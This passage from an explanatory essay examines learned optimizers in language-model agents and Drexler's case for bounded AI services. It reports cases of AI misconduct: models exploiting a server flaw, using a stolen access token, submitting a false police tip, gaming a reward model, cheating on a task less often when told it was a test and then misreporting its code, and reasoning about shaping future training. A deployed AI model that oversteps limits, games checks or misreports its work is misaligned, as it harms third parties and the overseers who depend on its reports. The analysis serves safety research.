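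This predictor cannot meet the third condition, because its hypotheses include anything that language or computer code can express. Bengio and colleagues instead try to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They prove that, if training satisfies a condition on how far it can favour dangerous predictors,

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C\times R$$

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The researchers expect R to be small because they consider only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. They expect C to be small because training receives no signal from the consequences of predictions. The inequality gives little reassurance without these arguments, which are not proofs. The first unit test shows how both expectations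 could fail in a system with fewer restrictions. A single prediction above 0.5 was enough to change the later data, and the learners that made it multiplied through a kind of selection that Bengio and colleagues forbid.

A typical forecasting service would meet these conditions only in part. Suppose a company sells traffic forecasts and retrains its model every month. The data are fixed during each training run because the model learns from stored records, but each month's new records include the effects of earlier forecasts on drivers. Weather forecasts would not affect later records in this way, because they don't change the weather.

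Training on the error of each recorded forecast meets the second condition. The company would violate it by trying several versions of the model on its customers and keeping the most accurate one, because this is the kind of selection that made learners fail the unit tests. Choosing between versions by their accuracy on old records would avoid this, but that accuracy is a less reliable guide to how they will perform on current traffic.

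Whether the third condition is met depends on what the company has built. A linear model of traffic at a few hundred junctions is too simple to contain an agent. But a forecaster based on a large language model already contains detailed models of how people pursue their goals, so the company could not assume that the forecaster met the condition just because its training loss measured only accuracy.

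## Language-model agents that act in the world

When a language model runs as an agent, a program carries out the commands the model writes, so the model's output can change a file or submit a form without a person stepping in. Many of today's general-purpose models work this way. It is hard to say whether they contain an optimizer with a goal of its own, partly because three processes happen at once and people often treat evidence about one as evidence about another.

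### One pass, many passes, and a loop with tools

In-context learning happens inside forward passes, each of which produces one token. If a pass contains a search, the search is over rules or tasks that could explain the examples in the input, scored by how well they fit. Any such search has to finish within the model's fixed number of layers. Researchers don't yet know whether models trained on ordinary text do anything like gradient descent during these passes.

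Written reasoning spreads the work over many passes. Asked to make 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8, a model might write that 8 + 8 + 7 = 23 and that the remaining 4 doesn't help, then try 7 − 8/8 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. The text now contains both the candidates and the condition they have to meet. Writing also lets the model run more layers in sequence than a single pass allows. A model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can run up to 60,000 in sequence, although results from the top layer return to the bottom layer only as tokens.

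In an agent loop, a program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser. The program runs each command the model writes, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. This lets the agent test a candidate action by carrying it out. Unlike a failed attempt at the arithmetic puzzle, which only produces text, a failed attempt to enter a server still acts on that server.

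| Process | What it may search | What could serve as the objective | What the output can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | Rules that explain the examples, or words to write towards | Fit to the examples, or the form of the text | The next token |
| Written reasoning | Partial solutions and plans | The condition stated in the problem, or an expected grade | The rest of the text |
| Agent loop | Actions, tried one after another | The assigned task, a test score, or a goal carried in the weights | Whatever the tools can reach |

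In written reasoning and agent loops, the objective is often a sentence in the prompt, and anyone can replace it by writing another. This makes a language-model agent far easier to retarget than the regression layer or the Sokoban network. If the agent compares plans by the outcomes they would produce, the whole system of network, text and tools is a world-directed optimizer, even if no single forward pass is one.

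Hubinger and colleagues, however, were concerned with an objective that training puts into the network and that stays there whatever the developers ask for, rather than one given in the prompt. To show that an agent has such a goal, researchers would need evidence that it pursues the same thing across unrelated tasks and adapts its methods to the circumstances. An agent that uses forbidden means to finish its assigned task has a different fault, because its goal came from the person who assigned the task.

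### Searching now, or reproducing earlier searches

A system can behave as if it pursues a goal without searching for anything at the time. AI safety researchers distinguish direct optimization, in which the system searches when a problem arrives, from amortized optimization, in which the system reproduces the results of searches that took place earlier. Let U(s, a) be how good answer a is in situation s. A direct optimizer computes

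$$a^*(s)=\arg\max_a\;U(s,a)$$

afresh for every situation. An amortized optimizer is a function π whose weights θ training has fitted in advance to good answers:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_s\left[d\big(\pi_\theta(s),\,a^*(s)\big)\right]$$

Here d measures how far the function's answer is from the good one. When a new situation arrives, the system only evaluates π and does not use U.

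Suppose a delivery van has eight stops, which it can visit in 40,320 different orders. A direct optimizer could add up the length of each route and keep the shortest. A network trained on thousands of solved examples could output an order without comparing any lengths. On ordinary days, both would produce short routes. If a bridge closed, the direct optimizer would avoid it as soon as someone updated the map. The network might keep sending the van across it unless its training had included closed roads.

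Much of what language models learn first is amortized in this sense. A published proof gives the result of a mathematician's search, usually without the failed attempts, and a model trained to predict proofs learns to produce such results. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model towards behaviour that was rewarded, and this too can produce good habits without an internal score. The CoinRun agents ran skilfully to the end of the level, although nobody had shown that they searched. Goal-directed behaviour is therefore weak evidence of internal search.

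Amortized training also doesn't rule out search inside a network. The network in Leela Chess Zero learned from the results of a hand-written search and developed some look-ahead of its own. Researchers disagree about how much search a language model could do internally. Some argue that a powerful direct optimizer needs loops and branching, which a forward pass of fixed length lacks. Others answer that nobody knows what direct optimization requires, and that the space of networks without loops is very large. The regression networks support the second view a little, since they carried out several steps of an optimization procedure in successive layers. Whichever view is right, a language model gains a loop when it writes out its reasoning and reads it in later forward passes.

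The two kinds of optimization also work well together. An agent with 1,000 possible actions at each of four steps has a trillion possible plans, too many to examine. If a language model proposes the five most promising actions at each step, only 625 plans remain. The amortized part makes the direct part feasible, and the combined system can handle problems that neither could alone. An agent that drafts several plans, predicts how each would turn out and carries out the best one works roughly like this, even though its proposals come from habits learned in training.

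### Plans for the end of a line

The best-known evidence of planning inside a language model concerns poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model out of 30 million "features", which often respond to a recognisable concept. They then traced which features led to a given word, and checked the explanation by changing those features in the original model.

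The model had to continue a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that it had planned the rhyme before starting the second line, rather than improvising until the last word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, and changing them there altered the final word, whereas the same change at any other position had no effect. The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted a comparison, which became "like a starving", and suppressing them made the model write a transition that suited "habit". In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

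This shows that the model chooses some words to prepare for a later one. It is less clear whether the model searches. Two candidates were active together and the model used one, but the researchers did not find it composing a line for each candidate and comparing the results. The model may instead retrieve rhyming words by learned association and then write towards the strongest. The Sokoban network remains the clearest example of a planner found inside a network, because researchers could follow how one route displaced another. The poetry plan also covers only one line, and its target changes with the poem, so it is neither a stable goal nor a task pursued too far.

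Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their features missed some plans. They got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *What's the Plan?* (2026) used simpler methods that work on many models. Steering a model's activations changed the sound a line would rhyme on, or the answer the model was preparing to give to a question. The paper found such planning in models with as few as one billion weights. If it is right that the mechanism is universal, finding a plan inside a model reveals little about whether the model is a dangerous kind of agent, since small models that nobody worries about have plans too.

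The same model also mixes stored answers with calculation. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. The model also used a direct association between Dallas and Austin. To add 36 and 59, it estimated the size of the sum along one path, looked up the last digit along another in what amounted to a memorized table, and combined the results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. This explanation was a plausible imitation of how people explain sums, which is a reason for caution when a model's written reasoning mentions a goal.

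### Finding an objective that researchers planted

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a language model to have a stable goal, to test whether anyone could find it. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that grades answers. The researchers first trained their language model on documents describing flaws that reward models supposedly had, such as giving higher marks to recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws.

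The model went on to exploit other flaws described in the documents, although training had never rewarded it for doing so. This is the most important result for the question of goals, because a model that had only learned a list of habits would have repeated the rewarded ones and ignored the rest. This model behaved as if it had learned the more general objective of getting high scores from the grader and used the documents to work out how.

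Four teams that did not know about this training then investigated the model, and three of them discovered the objective. Between them, those three used interpretability tools, prompts designed to expose the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not discover it.

Judged by its behaviour, the model had a stable goal, since it pursued the same thing in recipes and in unrelated requests, somewhat to the user's detriment. The experiment doesn't establish whether the model searched for ways to please the grader or had learned a broad rule that produced the same answers. The audit was also easier than a real one would be, because the training data contained documents that described the objective in detail, and a goal that arose by accident would leave no such documents. If auditors found nothing in an ordinary model, it could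 be because the model had no hidden objective or because their methods were too weak.

### A model that reasons about its own training

A hidden objective becomes more dangerous if the model protects it through deceptive alignment, by behaving well until training is over. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that one part of the reasoning this requires had appeared unprompted in GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model. In transcripts from standard tests, the model's written reasoning occasionally discussed how its present actions might shape later models. In some cases, the model wrote that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely later, and took this into account in deciding what to do.

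Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. It occurred in test environments that mentioned neither training nor future models. This is a concern because deceptive alignment depends on such reasoning. In the examples from GLM-5.3, the model appeared to believe it was protecting the goals its developers intended, but the same reasoning could protect other goals equally well.

The transcripts show that a current model can produce one of the main steps of deceptive alignment unprompted, which in 2019 was speculation about future systems. The model was considering its own future beyond the task, so this was not a case of pursuing a task too far. But the transcripts contain only occasional passages of such reasoning, which don't establish a stable goal. A model with a stable goal would consistently protect the same values in different situations and give something up to do so. It is still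 unclear whether anything in the model would use that step for a purpose its developers opposed.

Højmark and Newman guess that this reasoning grew out of reasoning about grades during reinforcement learning. Researchers at OpenAI describe a related habit called metagaming, in which a model reasons about how its environment will evaluate it. A model may correctly recognise an alignment test but wrongly infer that the test rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones. By the end of one kind of training, this reasoning had become so elaborate that the researchers struggled to say whether the model believed it was in training.

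A model that wanted only a high grade would have little reason to care how its successors behave, because its grade for the current run doesn't depend on them. So if the guess about its origin is right, update-aware reasoning may be a habit of thinking about training that has spread beyond the situations where it earned reward. It could also be the beginning of a concern for what happens after the run. Researchers could try to distinguish these possibilities by tracking the reasoning throughout training and varying what the model is told about how its outputs will be used. Højmark and Newman also recommend studying all of training, because studying only the finished model reveals little about when such reasoning began.

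Another weakness of tests on finished models is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post from November 2026, reports a quick experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, then Anthropic's newest model. The task offered an obvious forbidden shortcut, and the model took it in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it.

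The author called the result very tentative. The model may have hidden a tendency to cheat because somebody was measuring it, or the extra line may have worked as a reminder to behave. Either way, the cheating rate in a recognisable test could be a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use. In other runs, the model cheated and then misreported which numbers its code contained. At first, peralice mistook these runs for errors by the automatic grader.

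### Agents on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of incident. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to avoid a limit in one of their tools. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had very little impact.

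In the case that attracted the most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a form for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description, and submitted the form without a name. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The police treated the tip as spam. Anthropic found the incident 72 days later.

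Anthropic explains the false tip as example content, not an attempt to mislead anyone to achieve something. If that is right, the tip's effect in the world played no part in how the model chose it. This looks like neither a stable goal nor a task pursued too far, and the model had no obstacle to work around. The regression layer in the heater example similarly affected the world through a connection that someone else had made. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) also reports a case that may be of the same kind, in which agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form. None were processed.

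In other cases, models appear to have pursued a task too far. Claude Mythos Preview needed a tool hosted by a university for a scientific analysis but could not reach it. It found a script on the university's server that returned any file on request, used it to get the script's own source code, found a flaw there, and exploited it to run commands on the server. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, was helping a researcher with a statistics project when it took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee.

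Each step in the university case made sense only as a means to the next, and the model had to adapt to what it found. This is the kind of behaviour people mean by pursuing a goal. It is also a small example of instrumental convergence, because control of a server is useful for many purposes. But the purpose here came from the assignment. Nothing in the account suggests that the model sought control of the server for anything except the analysis, or kept its access for later.

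Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than four earlier ones, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four happened in security exercises where the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model can therefore damage a real target while carrying out an assigned attack on one that its instructions describe as imaginary. The Sokoban network was confined to its board partly because its outputs went nowhere else, whereas the Claude models' outputs reached real systems. These incidents are not evidence of a stable goal, because the models had been assigned to attack systems.

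These incidents are also poor evidence of how often agents behave this way. After finding the fourth security incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. It had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access and found no other case as severe. That suggests such incidents are rare in the company's own testing, but the first search had missed one, and the reviewer was a Claude model. An official at the oversight organisation Transluce, quoted by Bot Mutiny, welcomed the disclosure and argued that it showed the need for independent checks. Anthropic wrote its report from its own records, and outsiders have not had the same access.

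### Whether persistence is itself a goal

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", a tendency to work around a restriction when the task can't be completed as given. Persistence appeared in a scientific analysis, a statistics project and searches for gated data, so the tendency is stable across tasks, even though each task had its own target. The problem therefore remains, because persistence could itself be described as a learned objective, to complete whatever task is at hand or to earn whatever the grader would give for it. Training for high scores on many tasks would favour such an objective.

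One could equally describe the model's persistence as a habit. Training may have rewarded many runs in which a model tried another approach after an error message, and the model may treat a locked database as one more error message. On this view, the network has a strong tendency to try again but contains no score for completed tasks. An amortized policy would look just as persistent as a direct optimizer as long as the obstacles resembled those in training.

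An agent whose goal is to complete tasks might act to secure future chances to do so, for example by keeping its access to a server after finishing the analysis or by resisting a decision to replace it. An agent with only a habit would stop when the task ended, and would be less likely to invent a workaround for an obstacle unlike any it had met before. The agent in the university case was quite inventive, but training on programming and security problems includes many flaws like the one in that case, so the case doesn't show whether the agent had a goal or a habit.

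Evidence from inside the network could be more decisive. In a Sokoban-playing agent, researchers found where the plan was stored and overwrote it, and the agent followed the new plan. To identify a learned goal in a language-model agent, they would need to find a representation that influenced choices in the same direction across unrelated tasks, and show that changing it redirected the agent's plans but left its skills intact. A representation of the assigned task would not be enough, because any competent agent must have one. Nobody has shown this for a goal that arose in ordinary training, and the methods that explain a quarter of short prompts cannot yet explain an agent's work over thousands of steps.

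These agents may internally optimize a goal, or they may combine learned habits with search in the text they write. Both views remain reasonable, and each may be true of different models, or of the same model on different tasks. An agent could handle familiar work from habit and compare plans explicitly only when the habit fails, which is when its choices are hardest to predict from its past behaviour.

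## Whether optimization inside a task supports the case for AI services

Drexler thought developers could do without general-purpose agents that find their own way around obstacles. He argued in 2019 that powerful optimization becomes safer when developers aim it at a limited task, and that limited tasks can together cover almost everything people want from AI. A service that optimizes internally may support or undercut this view, depending on what "safer" means.

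### Drexler's case for bounded services

The case for AI services rests partly on separating learning from functioning. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well, and Drexler thinks that discussions of advanced AI confuse the two. An expert who took a drug that blocked new memories could still solve hard problems. Software systems routinely separate learning from functioning. Drexler's example is a fleet of self-driving cars that collect experience while a central service pools it and trains a new version. Testers can try that version before the cars download it, and the cars don't change themselves while driving, so nobody has to trust a system that rewrites itself as it works.

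The tasks are also limited: a translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating, and acquiring power would only waste the time it has for that sentence. Drexler argues that greater intelligence wouldn't change this, because almost any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal. He does accept instrumental convergence for goals that reach indefinitely into the future, and illustrates it with a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that even a goal as narrow as playing the best possible chess could justify turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery.

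His least familiar point is that stronger optimization can make a system less dangerous. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers and a bus will never set a speed record, because engineers shaped each for one purpose. In the same way, a well-optimized AI component would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Drexler attaches conditions to this. The objective must have limits in space, time and scope, and it should charge the system for the resources it uses and for unintended effects on people. In symbols, developers would train the service to maximize something like

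$$J = Q - aC - bE$$

where Q is the quality of the result, C the computation used, E the unintended effects, and a and b set the size of the two charges.

The penalty for computation removes planning that doesn't improve the result, but it leaves harmful planning that improves the result by more than the penalty. Only the penalty for unintended effects discourages that planning, and someone has to be able to measure those effects. Drexler suggests training a separate service to predict what people would disapprove of.

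Drexler returned to the subject in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He thought his account of how people develop and organize AI still fitted well, although the technology had developed in a way he hadn't expected. Language models strengthened his point about learning, since they become skilled by being trained on text, without acting in the world. They fit his point about optimization less well. In 2019 he had written that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, because training would remove abilities the task didn't need, but a language model can translate a letter and also suggest a route. Drexler answered that a general model can still fill a narrow role, given further training or a suitable prompt. But he also noted that a model able to imitate many kinds of people could act out the worst kinds of agent, and that general agents now looked easier to build than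 he had thought.

### What "safe" and "bounded" can mean

The claim that AI services are safe can mean that they will contain no learned optimizers, that any they do contain will have objectives confined to the task, or that the system they form together will have no goals about the world, whatever happens inside each service. Drexler argues at length that a system of services need not behave as a single agent, and his points about optimization are reasons to expect objectives confined to the task. He did not discuss learned optimizers as such. Rohin Shah, who summarized the 2019 argument and corresponded with Drexler about it, said that he would still worry about learned optimizers and didn't know what Drexler thought.

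The word "bounded" is just as ambiguous. A task is bounded if people ask for something limited, such as one translated page by noon. An objective is bounded if the system's own search scores only results within those limits. Effects are bounded if the output has little effect beyond its intended use. A system can have any one of these bounds without the others.

### Learned optimizers inside services

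Hubinger and colleagues cited Drexler's services as a way to restrict tasks while staying competitive, but the regression experiments showed that a narrow task can still be varied enough to favour a general method. Having to predict people could also make learned optimizers more likely. People plan and choose, so a network that models them well needs machinery for reasoning about choices, and Hubinger and colleagues thought it could reuse that machinery to make its own. Even a task that isn't about people, such as translation, may require this kind of reasoning if people produced the training data. Predicting what people would disapprove of, the service that Drexler wants to use as a check on the others, may require it too.

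Drexler wants developers to limit both the running time and the size of a service. As in the example of the single long maze, limiting running time discourages learned optimizers and limiting size encourages them, so the effects of the two limits would partly cancel out. Drexler agrees with Hubinger and colleagues on another measure, which is to let a service call a separate program that searches for routes. Training is then less likely to build a route search into the network, and people can find and limit the search in the separate program.

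Learned optimizers also weaken the separation between learning and functioning. Drexler cites RL² and *Learning to reinforcement learn* as evidence that reinforcement learning can produce things other than agents, but the networks in those projects kept learning with their weights frozen. In a similar objection to Drexler's point about learning, Shah argued that the worrying systems are those that learn or plan while in use. A company can test a fixed version of such a system thoroughly and still not know what it will learn from next month's inputs. As a partial remedy, Drexler proposes controlling what a system remembers from one job to the next. Erasing its memory after each job limits how far such learning can go, but also makes the system somewhat less useful.

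Dividing AI into services therefore doesn't guarantee keeping learned optimizers out of them. In a forum discussion of the 2019 paper, one participant asked whether preventing learned optimizers would make systems much less capable. The person who replied called this an open question but guessed that competitive general AI would inevitably contain them. Some services will be simple enough to work without them. For the rest, safety has to come from what the optimizers score and what their outputs can affect.

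### Objectives confined to the task

The small networks that researchers have examined fit Drexler's expectations quite well. The regression network scored only how well a rule fitted its examples, and the Sokoban network planned many moves ahead, but only on the board. Both had learned only from their own tasks. Drexler relies on this kind of limit when he argues that information missing from a system's inputs will also be missing from its outputs. For example, nobody could work out an encyclopedia article from a knowledge of physics alone. But a service based on a language model starts out with information about almost everything, including computers, companies and the training of AI, even if its task is as narrow as Sokoban.

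Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the proposal with Drexler several times, explained his doubts in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). In the discussion that followed, he asked what a service would do if it realised that seizing more resources would help it do its limited task better. He argued that the service would be unsafe if it seized them and would not be maximizing its objective if it didn't. Shah replied that it would seize them, and said the hope was that doing so would not improve its results before the task ended. He defined a bounded objective as one that counts results only up to a certain time, and observed that every existing method of building AI systems produced such objectives.

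A time limit of this kind gives some protection, but how much depends on the task. Seizing a data centre would take far longer than translating a sentence, but it might be worthwhile for a task that lasted a year. The protection also depends on the learned objective ending where the training reward ends. Training doesn't reward a network for caring about what happens afterwards, but it puts little pressure on the network to lose such an objective if it behaves equally well with it. Drexler's penalty on computation would add some pressure, since thinking about the distant future takes computation. In a large model that already reasons about many things, the saving might be too small to affect training.

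A more direct problem with the claim that optimization removes strange plans is that such plans can be easy to find and useful for the task. Shah's summary presented Drexler as arguing that a search for unusual plans, such as breaking out of a restricted environment, would rarely succeed, so training would eliminate the search. A commenter answered that breaking out is often easy because any set of restrictions has many holes that its designers can't recognise. The Claude model that took control of a university's server did so because this helped with the analysis it had been assigned. Stronger optimization for the analysis would not have discouraged that step unless the objective had penalized it.

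We can reasonably expect a learned optimizer's objective to stay confined to its task when the task is short, the network has learned little else, and nothing outside the task would improve the result. We have much less reason to expect this of a general model working on a long assignment with internet access, even if its instructions describe an ordinary job.

### Goals of the combined system

Drexler argues separately that a collection of services need not act like a single agent. A well-known theorem shows that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximizing some quantity, but the theorem doesn't extend to groups, whose members may compete or undermine one another. This can be useful in a system of services, because one service can propose a plan, another can look for faults in it, and a customer can consult either of them separately. Drexler compares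 the whole system to the world economy, which steadily gathers resources and improves its technology without a single mind planning it.

A commenter on the 2023 retrospective pointed out that this shows only that a group of agents need not act as one, not that services in particular won't. Drexler had listed conditions that make collusion harder, including a large number of participants, plans that fail if anyone defects, and participants with different histories and objectives. Services built on one language model share much of their history, and a flaw in that model's learned objective could appear in all of them. Another critic of Drexler's predictions argued that there are millions of copies of such models but only a handful of distinct AIs. Drexler's reply to the worry about collusion is that developers can make the copies differ through further training and prompts, and need not let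 them communicate or share a memory. That is true, but developers have to choose to take these measures.

Ngo doubted that a loose collection of services would last. Making each service more powerful makes it harder to keep safe, he argued, while making it less powerful makes it harder to combine with others into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many jobs also don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he didn't see how separate services for understanding and writing could share that impression. Shah agreed that the outcome depended on how well tasks can be split up. He expected collections of services to come first and more integrated systems to replace them, one task at a time, as data and computing power grew. By 2023 Drexler accepted that language models had significantly,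 though not decisively, weakened his claim that a single general system would be needlessly complicated.

Ngo also expected people to give up control gradually. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI system's advice or on how another carries it out, a company has little reason to keep the executive. It may then connect the services into one system and tell it to maximize shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous. Shah thought that people would keep making the important decisions for a long time, much as a driver follows a navigation app but checks that the road is open. Ngo answered that the AI would then be doing the chief executive's job, with people acting as a board of directors.

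Whether the combined system has goals about the world therefore depends on who connects the services and what they ask for. Drexler's example of how this could go wrong is a reinforcement learning system that has internet access and is rewarded when money flows into certain accounts. It could bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid. A commenter in 2023 expected strong demand for something like this, because services meet the needs of the productive economy but not an individual owner's wish to make money without supervision. Such a case requires neither a hidden goal nor collusion, because the owner supplies the goal.

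### A warehouse, three ways

A small example shows how some parts of the safety claim can hold while others fail. A warehouse sells one perishable product. Each week customers want 80, 100 or 120 units, with equal probability. A unit costs 6 and sells for 10, and any units left at the end of the week are worthless. Suppose each of the following networks searches internally, so none of them satisfies the claim that services contain no learned optimizers.

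| Version | What it searches | What it scores | What its output can affect | Which part of the claim holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster for a report | Models of weekly sales | Fit to past sales | A number that nobody acts on | Objective confined to the task; no goal about the world |
| The same forecaster, setting the stock | Models of weekly sales | Fit to past sales | Stock, and through it later sales | The same, although the effects now reach customers |
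| Ordering agent | Orders and what would follow from them | Profit | Stock, suppliers, rivals and customers | Neither, unless developers limit which profits count |

In the first version, the warehouse always has enough stock to meet demand, so sales equal demand. The forecaster reads the past sales in its input and predicts their average, 100. It meets the conditions for harmless data fitting because its forecasts don't change the data, training rewards only accuracy, and the candidates it considers are simple models of sales. Drexler's argument holds here even though the service contains an optimizer.

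Now the manager starts to stock exactly what the network forecasts, and each month the network forecasts the average weekly sales of the month before. Nobody changes the network. But the warehouse can't sell more than it has, so on average the numbers go like this:

| Month | Forecast and weekly stock | Average weekly sales | Average unmet demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 93.3 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 93.3 | 88.9 | 11.1 |
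| 3 | 88.9 | 85.9 | 14.1 |
| Eventually | 80 | 80 | 20 |

The forecast can fall but never rise. It settles at 80, which matches sales exactly every week, while a fifth of what customers want is missing from the shelves. The task is still bounded, and so is its objective, squared error on past sales. The search inside the network does not favor empty shelves. The effects extend beyond the forecast because the manager uses it to set the stock. Inspecting the network's objective would not reveal how to fix this. The manager could order 20 units more than the forecast, so that sales again equal demand and the forecast stays at 100, or record the requests that the warehouse couldn't meet.

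The ordering agent chooses how much to buy and is rewarded for profit. If it considers each week's profit separately, its best order is 100 units, which earns an average of 333, compared with 320 for 80 units and 280 for 120.

Suppose the agent can also buy up a rival's supply. This costs 2,400 for units the agent will throw away, but it lets the warehouse raise its price and earn 300 more each week. The purchase loses 2,100 over one week, breaks even after eight weeks, and gains 1,500 over a 13-week quarter. An agent that plans for the quarter, and knows enough about suppliers and rivals, would make the purchase. This is a small case of acquiring resources to control a market, and it follows from the reward the company chose, even though the company may still describe the agent's task as "ordering stock". A limit of one week would prevent the purchase, as Shah's account of bounded objectives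 suggests. A penalty of more than 1,500 for unintended effects would also prevent it, but someone would first have to think to count the harm to the rival and its customers.

The agent could also learn an objective other than profit. If units cost only 1 during training, ordering 120 gives both the highest sales and the highest profit, so an agent that values sales behaves the same in training as one that values profit. When the cost rises to 6, the agent that values sales still orders 120 and earns 280 a week instead of 333. This is a failure of inner alignment, but a mild one, because the agent only orders too much fruit. It does less harm than the agent that bought out the rival, which pursued exactly the objective it was given.

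In another design, closer to what Drexler recommends, one service estimates the probabilities of the three levels of demand, and a fixed formula works out the most profitable order. This design also orders 100 units and earns 333 a week, and no learned part of it compares actions by their results. Over the quarter it earns about 4,330, while the ordering agent earns about 5,830. The whole difference comes from the purchase, which isn't among the formula's options. A company that looked only at the totals would conclude that the ordering agent was better at ordering. Ngo's prediction that integrated systems will outcompete collections of services could also come true in this way, with some of the advantage coming from actions that a well-defined task would have excluded.

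### A service that builds services

Drexler's model needs services that develop other services, since otherwise the collection could not take on new tasks. Suppose the warehouse company sends its sales records to one of these builders and asks it to design a better forecaster using at most a day of computing time. The builder searches over designs and training methods, and scores each resulting forecaster by its error on records held back from training. Drexler considers this a bounded task like any other, because designing a system within a fixed budget doesn't require the designer to act on the world. The same would hold for a service that designs builders.

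Hubinger and colleagues identified two places where a learned optimizer could enter such a chain. The first is the final service. The builder is the base optimizer, and the forecaster it produces may run its own search, with an objective that the builder selected only through the forecaster's results. The second is the builder, which is designed to optimize the forecaster. If another service produced the builder through training, the builder's learned objective may differ from the one that service trained for.

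The warehouse example shows how a builder can cause trouble without a mistaken objective. If the company scores designs on held-back records from when stock was plentiful, a forecast of 100 does best. If it scores them by their accuracy after release, when forecasts set the stock, a forecast of 100 has an average squared error of 133 and a forecast of 80 has no error. A forecast of zero also has no error, because an empty warehouse sells nothing. The builder's task and objective are as bounded as before, but it now selects forecasters for their effect on stock. This can happen without either the builder or the forecaster having a goal about the world.

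A mistaken objective in a builder could spread further than one in a forecaster. If training has led the builder to favour designs that pass tests rather than designs that work, it may produce services that behave well mainly during testing. Even a builder that behaves well may produce services that don't, because safety properties need not pass from a designer to its designs. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to an older problem, in which an agent that doesn't resist correction creates other agents that do. A builder's output is also unusually hard to confine, because it is a program that people will run in places the builder's developers never considered.

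Drexler's safeguards suit this case better than a single agent. Different services can build, criticise and test, and people can compare designs from competing builders before releasing any of them. But a builder that must be able to produce any service is harder to examine than a fixed forecaster with one kind of output. One commenter on Shah's summary asked whether anyone would know how to make such a general system optimize for a bounded task. Ngo had the same doubt about a service that selects and coordinates others, since it would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to plan over very long periods to complete complex projects. Shah answered that a group of bounded services could also do the coordinating, which again assumes that the work can be divided.

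A builder will also build what people request, and they may request an agent. Drexler accepted that advanced services would make general agents easier to create, and he thought somebody would probably create one unless others actively prevented it. He hoped that by then people would have used the services to prepare defences. One critic saw no reason to expect this time to prepare, since anyone could ask for an agent as soon as the builders were good enough. The critic also doubted that helpful services would arrive before dangerous ones. Many dangerous services only have to solve narrow technical problems, while a service that helps people avoid bad decisions may need broad judgement. Builders that work best on tasks with a clear score would then supply the dangerous services earlier, even if every builder kept to its task.
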